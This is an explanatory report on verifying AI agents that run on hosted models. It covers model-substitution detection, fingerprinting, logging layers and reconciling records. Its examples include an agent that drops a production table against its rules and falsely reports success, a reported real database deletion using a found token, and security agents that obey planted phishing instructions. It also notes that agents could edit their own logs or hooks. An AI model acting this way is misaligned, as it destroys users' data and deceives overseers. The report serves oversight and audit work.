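# Verifying an AI agent's intent and actions when the model runs as a black box on a provider's servers

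## What can and cannot be seen of an agent on a hosted model

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, browsing websites or sending messages. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model: the loop that keeps the agent going, its tools, the handling of its input, and its safety controls. One of the eleven harnesses is only about 100 lines of code.

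The harness and the model usually run in different places, under different companies. The harness runs on machines controlled by an operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent up. The model runs on the servers of a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The provider answers requests over the internet but doesn't let outsiders see the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that almost all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Only the leading AI companies and some Chinese developers run their own models. For most other operators the model is a black box, and they see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out.

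Verifying such an agent means working out, from evidence outside the model, which model ran, what it received, what it did and why.

### One step, from request to result

In a hypothetical case, a small company uses a coding agent that runs on a provider's model. The project folder contains a memory file, which the harness inserts into the model's input. The file includes a rule against writing to the production database, the live database that holds customer data. A developer asks the agent to delete some leftover test records. A few minutes later, the production orders table is gone, and the agent reports in its final message that it successfully cleaned up the test data.

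Every action in that session went through the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a request from base instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, and then a series of messages. The messages contain, in order, a description of the sandbox (the limits on what commands can touch), any instructions from the operator, the "user instructions" that the harness gathers from several sources, the working directory, and the user's message. A memory file such as AGENTS.md is part of the user instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses CLAUDE.md in much the same way, and according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the harness includes the file's full content in every request.

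The harness then sends the request across the API boundary to the provider, where OpenAI's server turns it into the prompt that the model processes. Bolin notes that the server sets the order of the first three items (system message, tools, instructions) and supplies the content of the system message. So an operator who keeps a perfect copy of every request still does not have the exact text that reached the model.

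The server returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In the database case, the tool is a command shell and the argument is the command that drops the table. Codex may also receive a reasoning item, which contains a readable summary and an encrypted block. The harness sends the block back with the next request, and OpenAI's server can decrypt it. The operator therefore receives the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, in a form the operator cannot read.

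Nothing has happened to the database yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own". The harness runs the command and returns the output, unless the operator has blocked the command with a permission rule or a hook (a piece of code that runs before a tool call). If the command is blocked, the model receives a rejection message as the result. The company in the invented case had no such block, only a line in a memory file, which is input text that the model may or may not follow.

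Some tools never run on the operator's machine. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and one request can trigger several of these before a response comes back. The operator then reads a report of what ran, whereas the operator's own software would run an ordinary tool.

The harness appends each tool call's result to the history, sends the whole history again, and repeats until a response arrives without a tool call. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so an investigator can find nearly everything the harness sent earlier in a single saved request from late in the session. This holds only until the conversation outgrows the context window (all the text the model can see when it produces a response) and the harness compacts the history. Anthropic's version replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific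 instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, but CLAUDE.md is kept because the harness reinserts it each time. OpenAI's version replaces the older material with an encrypted item, so from then on the operator cannot read part of the model's input, even in the operator's own files.

| Part of the step | Where it happens | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering instructions, memory files and history | Operator's harness | Operator; provider once the request arrives |
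| Final prompt, with the provider's system message | Provider | Provider |
| Weights and activations | Provider | Provider |
| Full reasoning text | Provider | Provider; the operator often gets a summary |
| Tool call | Crosses from provider to harness | Both |
| Running an ordinary tool | Operator's machine | Operator; the provider gets whatever result the harness returns |
| Running a provider-side tool | Provider | Provider; the operator gets a report |
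| Change to a database, website or mailbox | Outside service | The service, and the operator as far as the service allows |

### Who wants to check, and what they have to go on

The user who gave the task sees what the product displays, which varies widely. Some products show a trace, the time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents in their index provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six more show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many agents sold to businesses, public documents do not make clear whether anyone can monitor a single run.

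The operator can see more, because it holds the requests, the responses and the record of what the harness executed. But "the operator" is often several firms. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which one company hosts the machines, another controls the model, others expose the tools, and the owner of the application supplies code and data. In a real incident much like the invented one, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the firm's production database. The harness was Cursor, the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by the cloud company Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. By Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent had found an access token in an unrelated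 file, and Railway's system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. Railway later restored the data. A full reconstruction would need records from PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway.

The provider has the model and usually has logs for each account, but it sees only what passes through the API. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026), the provider does not observe the agent's external actions, its tools, or anything the operator's software did to the text before it reached the API. In the database case, the provider's log would contain a request to run a command and some text that the harness sent back as the result. The provider would have to rely on the operator to learn whether a table had really disappeared.

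People harmed by an agent are worst off when they have no contract with either side, such as a customer whose order vanished or the owner of a website that an agent overwhelmed. They can see the damage, the network traffic and perhaps the account that acted, but none of these identifies the provider, the session or the operator. Chocron and colleagues call this split between the outside view and the provider's view the "observability gap". Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation of its own agents. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations met. Ordinary agents are not much easier to recognise. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is acting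 for 21 of the 30 agents. Only seven publish the stable identifiers and address ranges that would let a website confirm where a visit came from, and six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

An outside auditor, finally, sees what the provider chooses to grant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators mostly work through the same API as paying customers and rarely, if ever, receive chains of thought, model internals or even basic documentation of training and deployment. Serious incidents have not changed this much. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

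### Levels of access

The usual terms for these differences come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI systems.

- Black-box access lets someone design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, for instance some activations, or the probabilities from which the model samples its next word.
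- White-box access is full access: weights, activations, gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output) and the ability to fine-tune, that is, to train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access concerns the system's development and deployment. It can include source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations.

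The first three are increasing levels of access. The last is separate, since an auditor could hold the training documents without being able to query the model, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. This would address one of the providers' worries about granting deeper access.

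With only black-box access, an investigator can run test sets, write adversarial inputs by hand, and use automated, gradient-free searches to find inputs that cause failures. The investigator cannot examine the system's components separately. A hosted model may have input and output filters, and Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let anyone study these apart from the model. If the agent in the database case had refused the developer's request, the company might not have been able to tell whether the model or a filter was responsible.

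Chains of thought and logs are important evidence about agents, but they fit the scheme awkwardly. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes the chain of thought as grey-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats it as an occasional addition to black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* also classes logs as outside-the-box, which is right for the provider's logs, but an operator needs nobody's permission to use its own trace. The levels were made for models, and an agent is only partly a model, so "black-box" is best used for the model alone. The company with the missing table, for example, has black-box access to the model and a complete view of its own harness, while the provider has full access to the model but sees the harness only through the requests that arrive.

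Researchers disagree about how much an audit can establish with only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this access, while Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous audit. Much depends on what the audit is meant to find out.

### Four questions about the missing table

*Which model ran?* The company's request named a model, and the response presumably carried the same name, but that name is only the provider's claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists, as a practical problem for evaluators, providers that swap in weaker or quantized models (compressed versions that are cheaper to run) under heavy load without notice. If that happened here, the company's earlier tests of the agent may be weak evidence about the system that dropped the table.

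A memory file on disk with its prohibition intact is little proof that the model received the prohibition. The harness may have started in the wrong folder and never loaded the file, or it may have loaded an older copy. Memory text is delivered when it arrives in the model's input and used when it changes what the agent does. It can easily be delivered without being used.

The company has three records of what the agent did: the tool call in the harness's trace, the database's own log, and the agent's closing message. The closing message is a self-report, the agent's own account of what it did, read or intended, and in this case it is wrong. The trace and the database log are better evidence, partly because they come from separate systems, so a mistake in one may show up when the two are compared.

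*Why did it do it?* This question is about intent, meaning what the agent was trying to do and whether it knew that this went against its instructions. The model may have mistaken the production database for the test one. It may have processed the rule but treated the developer's request as an exception, or it may have knowingly broken the rule and then concealed this in its closing message. Each explanation would leave the same command in the trace and the same damage to the database. The earlier answers can rule out some explanations, since an agent that never received the rule cannot have knowingly broken it, but they usually won't show which one is correct.

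Lack of access to the model's internals probably hinders an investigator most on this last question. Goyal and colleagues varied how much access, data and computing power a simulated auditor had. They found that access to the model's internals mattered more for detecting lies and manipulation than for measuring unfair treatment of groups, where data and computing power mattered more. They tested lie detection on single replies from four language models, not on agents doing long tasks, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to agents.

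## Checking which model answered

When an operator requests a model by name, the provider's software decides which model that name refers to. Some names are aliases, and the provider can point an alias at a new model at any time. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran four coding agents and found afterwards that one had used an unplanned model, one had recorded two model names within single steps, and one had recorded only an alias.

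Even when a customer requests a model by a fixed name, the provider may swap in a weaker or quantized model, update the model without notice, or make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing its most likely next words, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites a comparison of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Some matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time on rough measures of tool calling, which agents depend on.

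Resellers also make it harder to know which model answered. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each serve a particular model) from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

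Asking a model what it is works badly as a check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried it on several open models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The answers gave a family name or a developer at best, and questions about size or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time. A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) stating that the model was Meta's Llama usually made it identify itself as Llama.

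### Comparing outputs with a reference

Better checks compare the suspect endpoint's outputs with those of a reference, an endpoint or local copy that the auditor trusts to run the right model. Models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so a single answer proves little. Over many answers, however, the output frequencies differ from model to model.

Suppose an auditor repeatedly asks both endpoints to pick A or B. The reference model picks A 70% of the time, and a cheaper substitute would pick it 50% of the time. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of flagging an honest endpoint (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching the substitute (the power). The usual approximation for the number of queries to each endpoint is:

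n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and reflect the two chosen error rates. The second bracket measures how much the counts vary by chance, and the last is the gap between the models. Because the formula squares the gap, small gaps take many more queries to detect. If the provider sends only a fifth of its traffic to the substitute, A comes up 66% of the time, and the auditor needs about 2,100 queries a side.

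*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied the same idea to longer text. The researchers gave 25 snippets of Wikipedia to the two sources being compared and collected about ten continuations per snippet from each. They then counted the positions where two continuations had the same token. If both sources run the same model, continuations from different sources should agree about as often as continuations from the same source. The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

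Cai and colleagues looked for ways to beat such tests. When a quantized copy produced 20% of the outputs and the original model produced the rest, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an honest endpoint. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models from the originals by their text were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

Newer tests are cheaper and better at catching partial substitution, but differences between honest providers can also trigger them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests endpoints by requesting random digits and strings, because each model's answers are biased in their own way. When the substitute differed clearly enough from the advertised model and handled 30% of traffic, the test caught it 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. If the auditor already had samples from the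 substitute, the test could also estimate the substitute's share of traffic to within four percentage points. But it also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, which the researchers attributed to quantization and differences in low-level software. A failed test is therefore fairly weak evidence that anyone swapped the model.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to the A-or-B example. The test asks the model to choose among letters, numbers or colours, using five questions and 250 requests in all. It had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. For some models, though, a small change in settings was enough to make the right model fail, so an auditor cannot tell from a failure alone whether the provider is running a different model or the right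 one with different settings.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish changed settings from a model substituted on some requests. It scores each response by how surprising it would be coming from the claimed model. A different temperature (the setting for how randomly a model chooses words) or an extra system prompt tends to shift all the scores together. Occasional substitution instead adds a few responses that stay surprising after the auditor corrects for that shift. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, calibrated on the same range of honest settings, had zero power in the settings tried. In one of its failures, under ordinary user settings, API-TAIL never caught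 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, which is a swap a provider might try.

For agents, tool choice may be a more relevant signal than writing style. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often two endpoints choose each available tool in a fixed set of situations.

All these tests need a reference, and for closed models such as GPT and Claude the only one is usually the provider's own official endpoint. Comparing with it can expose a reseller, but it can expose the provider only if an auditor has kept earlier samples and finds that the endpoint has changed. *API-TAIL* cannot help because it needs the model's weights. A dishonest provider may also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. In the database case, the company would run its tests after the table was gone, so a match would show what the endpoint serves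 now but would be weak evidence about the session that did the damage.

### Using token probabilities

Some APIs also return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities that the model assigned for each token, known as logprobs. In the A-or-B example, a single reply with logprobs would show the 70% almost directly.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that sends the letter "x", asks for one token back, and compares average logprobs between two periods. It has to use averages because the values fluctuate slightly even between identical requests. On open models, the monitor detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 text comparison.

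The researchers then watched 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability, and none were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider has confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers wrote to four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

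The main weakness of checks that rely on logprobs is that many endpoints don't return them. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. Cai and colleagues report that Anthropic offered no logprobs in March 2025, and point out that a provider could return genuine values only when it suspects an audit. Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, notes that the full set of scores behind a single token can serve as a signature that identifies the model, but that anyone who can read those scores can forge it.

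Without logprobs, an auditor can look for prompts on which two next tokens are nearly tied. A slight change in the model then changes which token it outputs, and the auditor can see this in ordinary text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found such prompts for most of the endpoints they tested and cut the cost of monitoring thirtyfold. Like the logprob monitor, this method detects a change but doesn't identify its source, which could be the weights, the system prompt or just the hardware.

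### Fingerprinting the model and its hidden instructions

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) identifies models through ordinary conversation, which is harder to spot than odd requests for random letters. A "detective" model chatted about topics such as customer support with agents built from six base models and 40 system prompts. A classifier using word choice, punctuation and length then named the base model correctly 98% of the time. However, it could choose only among those six, so it would label any other model as whichever of them it most resembled.

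There are too many system prompts, and operators change them too often, to check an agent against a list of candidates. White and colleagues therefore trained another model to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, and tested it on prompts it had never seen. They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The AUC was 0.77 from one pair of conversations and 0.94 from 50 conversations per agent. It fell by 0.10 when another model paraphrased every reply. On the real chatbots of five airlines, with names and flight details disguised, it was 0.87 from one pair and 0.93 from 50 conversations per agent.

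These figures are good enough to generate leads. An operator could use the method to detect a change in a provider's hidden instructions, and someone harmed by an unknown agent could link it to an earlier one. But even with 50 conversations per agent, the threshold that caught 76% of true matches also matched 7% of unrelated pairs. An investigator who compared one agent with 1,000 others would get about 70 false matches. Two operators who had copied the same prompt would also look like the same operator.

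Identifying a model from its outputs also has a theoretical limit. If we treat a model as a formal language, meaning the set of all texts it could produce, identifying it is a problem that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied in 1967. Gold showed that for some infinite families of languages, no procedure is guaranteed to settle on the right one from examples alone, however many it gets. A short list of candidates makes identification easier, at least for models that always give the same output for the same input. For models that choose words at random, researchers have constructed cases in which even a finite list isn't enough. In practice, one model could write almost any text that another can, and anyone can create new candidates by fine-tuning an open model. Text can make one candidate much more likely than the others on the list, but it can't show that the list is complete.

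### Checks that need the provider's help

Running the model again with the same weights and exact input can give a different output, so comparing the results isn't enough. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. That order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. A verification method has to tolerate this noise while still catching real changes.

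A provider can keep a small record of the model's activations as it answers, which a verifier then checks by running the finished text through a trusted copy of the model. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and in its experiments it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models fails on small deviations such as quantization, although a separate detector they trained on the underlying data caught 4-bit quantization well. A more basic problem with activation records is that a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the correct model afterwards, and produce a perfect record.

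Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words as well. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. A starting number called a seed fixes the noise. If the provider and verifier share the seed, the verifier can work out which token should have won at each step:

total = model's score for the token + temperature × noise

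The verifier subtracts the total of the provider's token from that of the token it expected. The result is zero when the tokens match, as over 98% do, and small when the totals are so close that rounding could have changed which token was chosen. Averaging the results over 300 tokens separated a 4-bit quantized model from the original with an AUC above 0.999. A variant that uses compressed activations needed only two tokens. The method had more trouble detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on one model when the honest runs used for comparison included different types of GPU.

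Anyone can apply Token-DiFR to an open-weight model by turning off random sampling, which makes the seed unnecessary. For a closed model, the provider would have to give a trusted party access to the weights.

A provider could still cheat by using a cheaper model to answer users and the real one to answer verifiers. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) addresses this by making the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features before it knows what the verifier will check. The provider cannot change the record later without being detected. It can still fake a record by running the real model alongside the cheaper one, but doing so would save it no money.

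Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for the trusted copy, because they show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days.

Hardware attestation is far more practical. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that even the provider's staff cannot alter unnoticed. The chip computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the software and weights and signs it, and the user compares it with a published value. Since the hash doesn't reveal the weights, this can work for closed models. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, and the wait for the first token rose by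 16%.

Attestation avoids the noise problem because it checks what the provider loaded and ignores the output. However, the user has to trust the chip maker, and someone independent has to confirm that the published hash belongs to the advertised model. Attestation is probably the best option for an operator who needs to be sure about a closed model, but it requires suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation.

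### What a confirmed identity leaves open

Many models let the customer choose how much reasoning to pay for, and a reseller can serve the right model but quietly lower that level. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) test for this in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* by sending each problem twice in random order, once at the paid level and once at a lower one. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, and seven wins in a row for the paid level would happen less than 1% of the time. The test could certify 20 of 27 models. Six of seven commercial resellers failed on at least one model, some by lowering the paid level and others by raising a low one, which increases the bill when customers pay by the token.

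Hidden instructions matter too. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached the version of xAI's Grok that runs on the social network X. A hash of the weights would have been the same before and after each change.

The model's output is partly random, even when the weights, settings and instructions are all confirmed. In the database case, the same model with the same input might drop the table in one session and ask for confirmation in the next. The company's earlier tests, even if run on the same model, can at best estimate the odds of such a mistake.

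## Recording what the agent did

An investigator needs records to find out what happened in a particular session. An agent usually leaves five layers of records, written by different parties.

| Layer | Who writes it | What it captures | What it misses | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model | What the agent claims it did | Anything the model omits or gets wrong | Yes, entirely |
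| Harness transcript | The harness, usually on the operator's machine | Prompts, tool calls and their results | Effects of a command that don't appear in its output | Often, if the agent has a shell on the same machine |
| Recorder at the API boundary | A relay that the operator runs, or the provider | Every request and response | Whether the harness ran a call, and how | Only with access to the relay |
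| Service logs | The database, website or mail server | Requests that arrived, and the account behind them | The user's request, and often the session | Only if its account has rights over the logs |
| Snapshots before and after | Backup software or the service | The net change in files or data | Reads, changes later undone, and who made each change | Only if it can reach the stored copies |

### The five layers

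Users often have only the agent's self-report, which is the weakest evidence of what it did. The model writes this report like any other text, and nothing forces it to match what the harness ran. Dhuri ran coding agents and found that hidden tests contradicted some of their claims to have finished a task. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a simulated team of security agents that received a phishing email containing planted instructions. The agents trusted each other's outputs, released the quarantined mail and reported the attack as resolved.

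An action ledger, a readable list of what the agent did on the user's behalf, is a better source for users. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research, cite OpenAI's proposal for such ledgers as a way to let users check an agent without approving every step. A ledger is an improvement only if software compiles it from the transcript, because one written by the model is another self-report.

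The harness transcript is usually the most detailed layer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built the auditing framework HarnessAudit, collected transcripts from Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. All three save a session as text files with one record per line, and the researchers could pair each tool call with its result. However, an agent with an unrestricted shell on the same machine could in principle edit these files. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code's transcript can also lag behind the live conversation, so a copy taken mid-session may lack the latest messages.

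Claude Code can produce a second record through hooks, which can run after tool calls as well as before them. A hook receives the tool's name and arguments along with several identifiers, and it can post them to an outside web address as the session runs. This gets a copy off the machine quickly, but it has gaps:

- Successful and failed calls trigger different events, so a logger attached only to successes misses every failure.
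- If the logging hook crashes or times out, the tool call usually goes ahead without a record. An operator who would rather stop the agent has to configure the hook that way.
- A hook can rewrite a command before it runs, so the command that the model proposed may not be the one that the harness executed.
- Claude Code normally applies edits to its hook settings while it is running. An agent that can edit a project's settings file could therefore remove the project's hooks, though not those that an administrator has set centrally.

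Claude Code can also export telemetry to a central collector, but Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists this as off by default. A full trace also requires turning on separate settings for prompt text, the model's responses and the details of tool calls. In the database case, a company that had turned on only the main setting would know that the agent had run a shell command, but not that the command dropped a table.

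A recorder at the API boundary copies each request and response. It also captures tool results, but one step late, because the harness sends them with its next request. If the session ends straight after a command, the recorder never gets that command's result. Unlike the harness's current history, the recorder keeps the early requests after the harness compacts the conversation. However, it isn't fully independent of the transcript. If a fault in the harness garbles a command's output, both will contain the same garbled text, so their agreement proves nothing about what the command did.

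Service logs come from a separate system, so they can expose such a fault. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that every service log the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. It notes that traditional logs typically capture only the event, such as "payment executed", without the user's intent or the approvals behind it. If the developer and the agent also share database credentials, the database's log can't show which of them acted.

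Snapshots can reveal changes that nobody logged. They work best when the operator takes them immediately before and after the agent's run, since a nightly backup mixes the agent's changes with everybody else's. They don't reveal data theft, because an agent that reads the customer table and emails it to a stranger leaves the table unchanged.

### What a trace should contain

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. It represents each operation as a span, a timed entry that can sit inside a parent span, so that a tool call can appear within the agent run that led to it. The fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, together with those that Liu and colleagues and Kuehlewind and Birkholz use, give roughly this list for a usable trace:

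- the agent's identifier and version, the conversation's identifier, and the person or organisation for whom the agent acts
- the model that the harness requested, the model named in the response, the response's identifier, and settings such as temperature
- the system instructions, tool definitions, input messages and output messages, in full
- for each tool call, an identifier, the tool's name, the arguments, the result and any error
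- the permissions in force at the time, and any approval that changed them
- a timestamp and a sequence number, since clocks on different machines can disagree
- the identifier of the event that led to this one

A trace can follow the OpenTelemetry format and still lack much of this. The format makes the messages, system instructions and tool definitions optional, partly because they are likely to contain sensitive information, and it lets recording software shorten the messages. The software records the provider's name based on the information available to it, so the name may differ from that of the company that served the model. The format is also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

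The recorded arguments of each action need enough detail to identify what the agent acted on. In one set of agent traces that Zhang, Yang and Xu replayed, the entry for a browser click included the page element's number but not the text of the button or link. Their monitor missed two harmful runs because the traces didn't show what the agent had clicked.

### Linking a request to its effects

Within one harness, investigators can link records mainly through identifiers. Claude Code gives each session, user prompt, tool call and sub-agent its own identifier, and a hook's record can include all four. An investigator can therefore trace a suspicious command back to the prompt that the agent was handling. But that prompt may not have come from a person, because the event for a new prompt also fires on turns that Claude Code starts by itself.

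The chain of records tends to break where the request moves to another company's system. In an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that develops internet standards, Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a way to continue the chain. (Such drafts last at most six months, and this version expired on 19 November 2026.) In their design, the user's software, the agent and the service each write their own records. Every record carries a shared trace identifier and identifies the event that caused it. The identifiers can travel in web headers or inside the access token that the agent presents to the service.

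The draft defines four types of record. Interaction records hold prompts and approvals, and action records hold what took effect at a service. Delegation records show when an agent passed some of its authority to another agent, and authorisation transition records show when permissions changed. In the draft's examples, record int-001 holds a user's request. The agent then creates a calendar event, recorded as act-456 with int-001 as its parent. Next it gives a sub-agent permission to send email, recorded as del-789 with act-456 as its parent. If the sub-agent sent an embarrassing email, an auditor could follow the parent links back to the user's request.

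The examples also show, perhaps by accident, why permissions need timestamps. The agent writes to the calendar at 10:00, but the user doesn't extend its permission from reading the calendar to writing to it until 10:02. In a real trace, an auditor would want to know how the agent could write before it had permission.

Some of this linking already works. When an operator turns on an option, Anthropic's Claude Code passes the trace identifiers to every shell command it runs. If the command starts a program that records its own spans, those spans appear under the tool call. In the database case, a company script with built-in tracing would connect the agent's command to the work the script did. If a program recorded no spans, the investigator would have to match records by time, account and command text. Liu and colleagues needed a similar workaround for Codex, matching each session file to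 an agent by its working directory.

When several agents work together, someone has to keep their records consistent. Bengio and colleagues assign this to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. Tracing requests across services reduces privacy, because an identifier that lets an auditor follow a request also lets those services follow the user. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or using a different one for each service.

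### Reconciling the layers

With the records collected, an investigator can compare them as follows:

1. Split the agent's report into separate claims and find the tool call behind each one.
2. For each tool call that should have reached a service, find the entry in that service's log.
3. For each log entry that should have changed something, find the change by comparing the snapshots.
4. Go through the records again in reverse, from each change to a log entry, a tool call and a claim.
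5. Flag everything that has no match, and every match in which the details differ.

Checking each claim in the agent's report against the record of its actions catches claims of work that never happened. Actions that the agent took but didn't report are often more serious, and reviewers can find them by starting from the record and checking whether the report mentions each action.

Suppose the company with the missing table does this and finds the following:

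| Agent's report | Tool call | Database logs | Change | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Successfully cleaned up the test data" | Command to drop the orders table, with no database named | Drop statement in the production log, nothing in the test log | Production orders table gone, test records still there | The claim doesn't match the database affected |
| Nothing | Command to list the tables | Query in the production log | None expected | Unreported connection to production |
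| Nothing | None | None | Monthly sales view gone from production | A change with no command of its own |

The first row shows why the transcript isn't enough. The command didn't name a database because the database client took the address from a setting on the developer's machine. A reader of the transcript alone could conclude that the agent had dropped a table of test orders, as its report implies. The production log and the surviving test records show that it dropped the production table instead.

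The sales view in the last row was lost because it was a saved query built on the orders table, and the agent had used an option that also removes anything that depends on that table. If the company had checked only the commands, it might not have noticed the loss until the end of the month.

The second row provides weak evidence about intent. If the table listing's output included the production server's name, the model had that name in its input before it dropped the table. An honest mix-up would then be less likely, but still possible.

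Many mismatches in real records have innocent causes. A blocked tool call has no log entry, and a rolled-back database transaction has a log entry but no lasting change. A retry can turn one call into two entries, and one script can produce thousands. An entry can also be missing because the logging failed. Investigators can use the flags to decide where to look, but they still need to find an explanation for each one.

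### Measuring violations across whole runs

HarnessAudit compares records in a similar way across many runs. Liu and colleagues wrote 210 tasks in eight domains, such as processing a refund, triaging a patient or fixing a software defect. The requests are all harmless, but the agent is also able to take risky actions, such as opening another customer's record. Most of the testing used teams of agents in different roles, with 4.6 agents per task on average.

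The framework collects evidence through channels designed so that the agents can't manipulate or anticipate them, and it doesn't count the agents' own reports as evidence. During a run, it logs every tool call, resource access and message between agents. It also takes snapshots of the environment before and after the run. The rules and scoring checkpoints stay hidden until the run is over. In seven of the domains, the agents use simulated services backed by a small database that starts with the same data each time. The software tasks use real files and tests.

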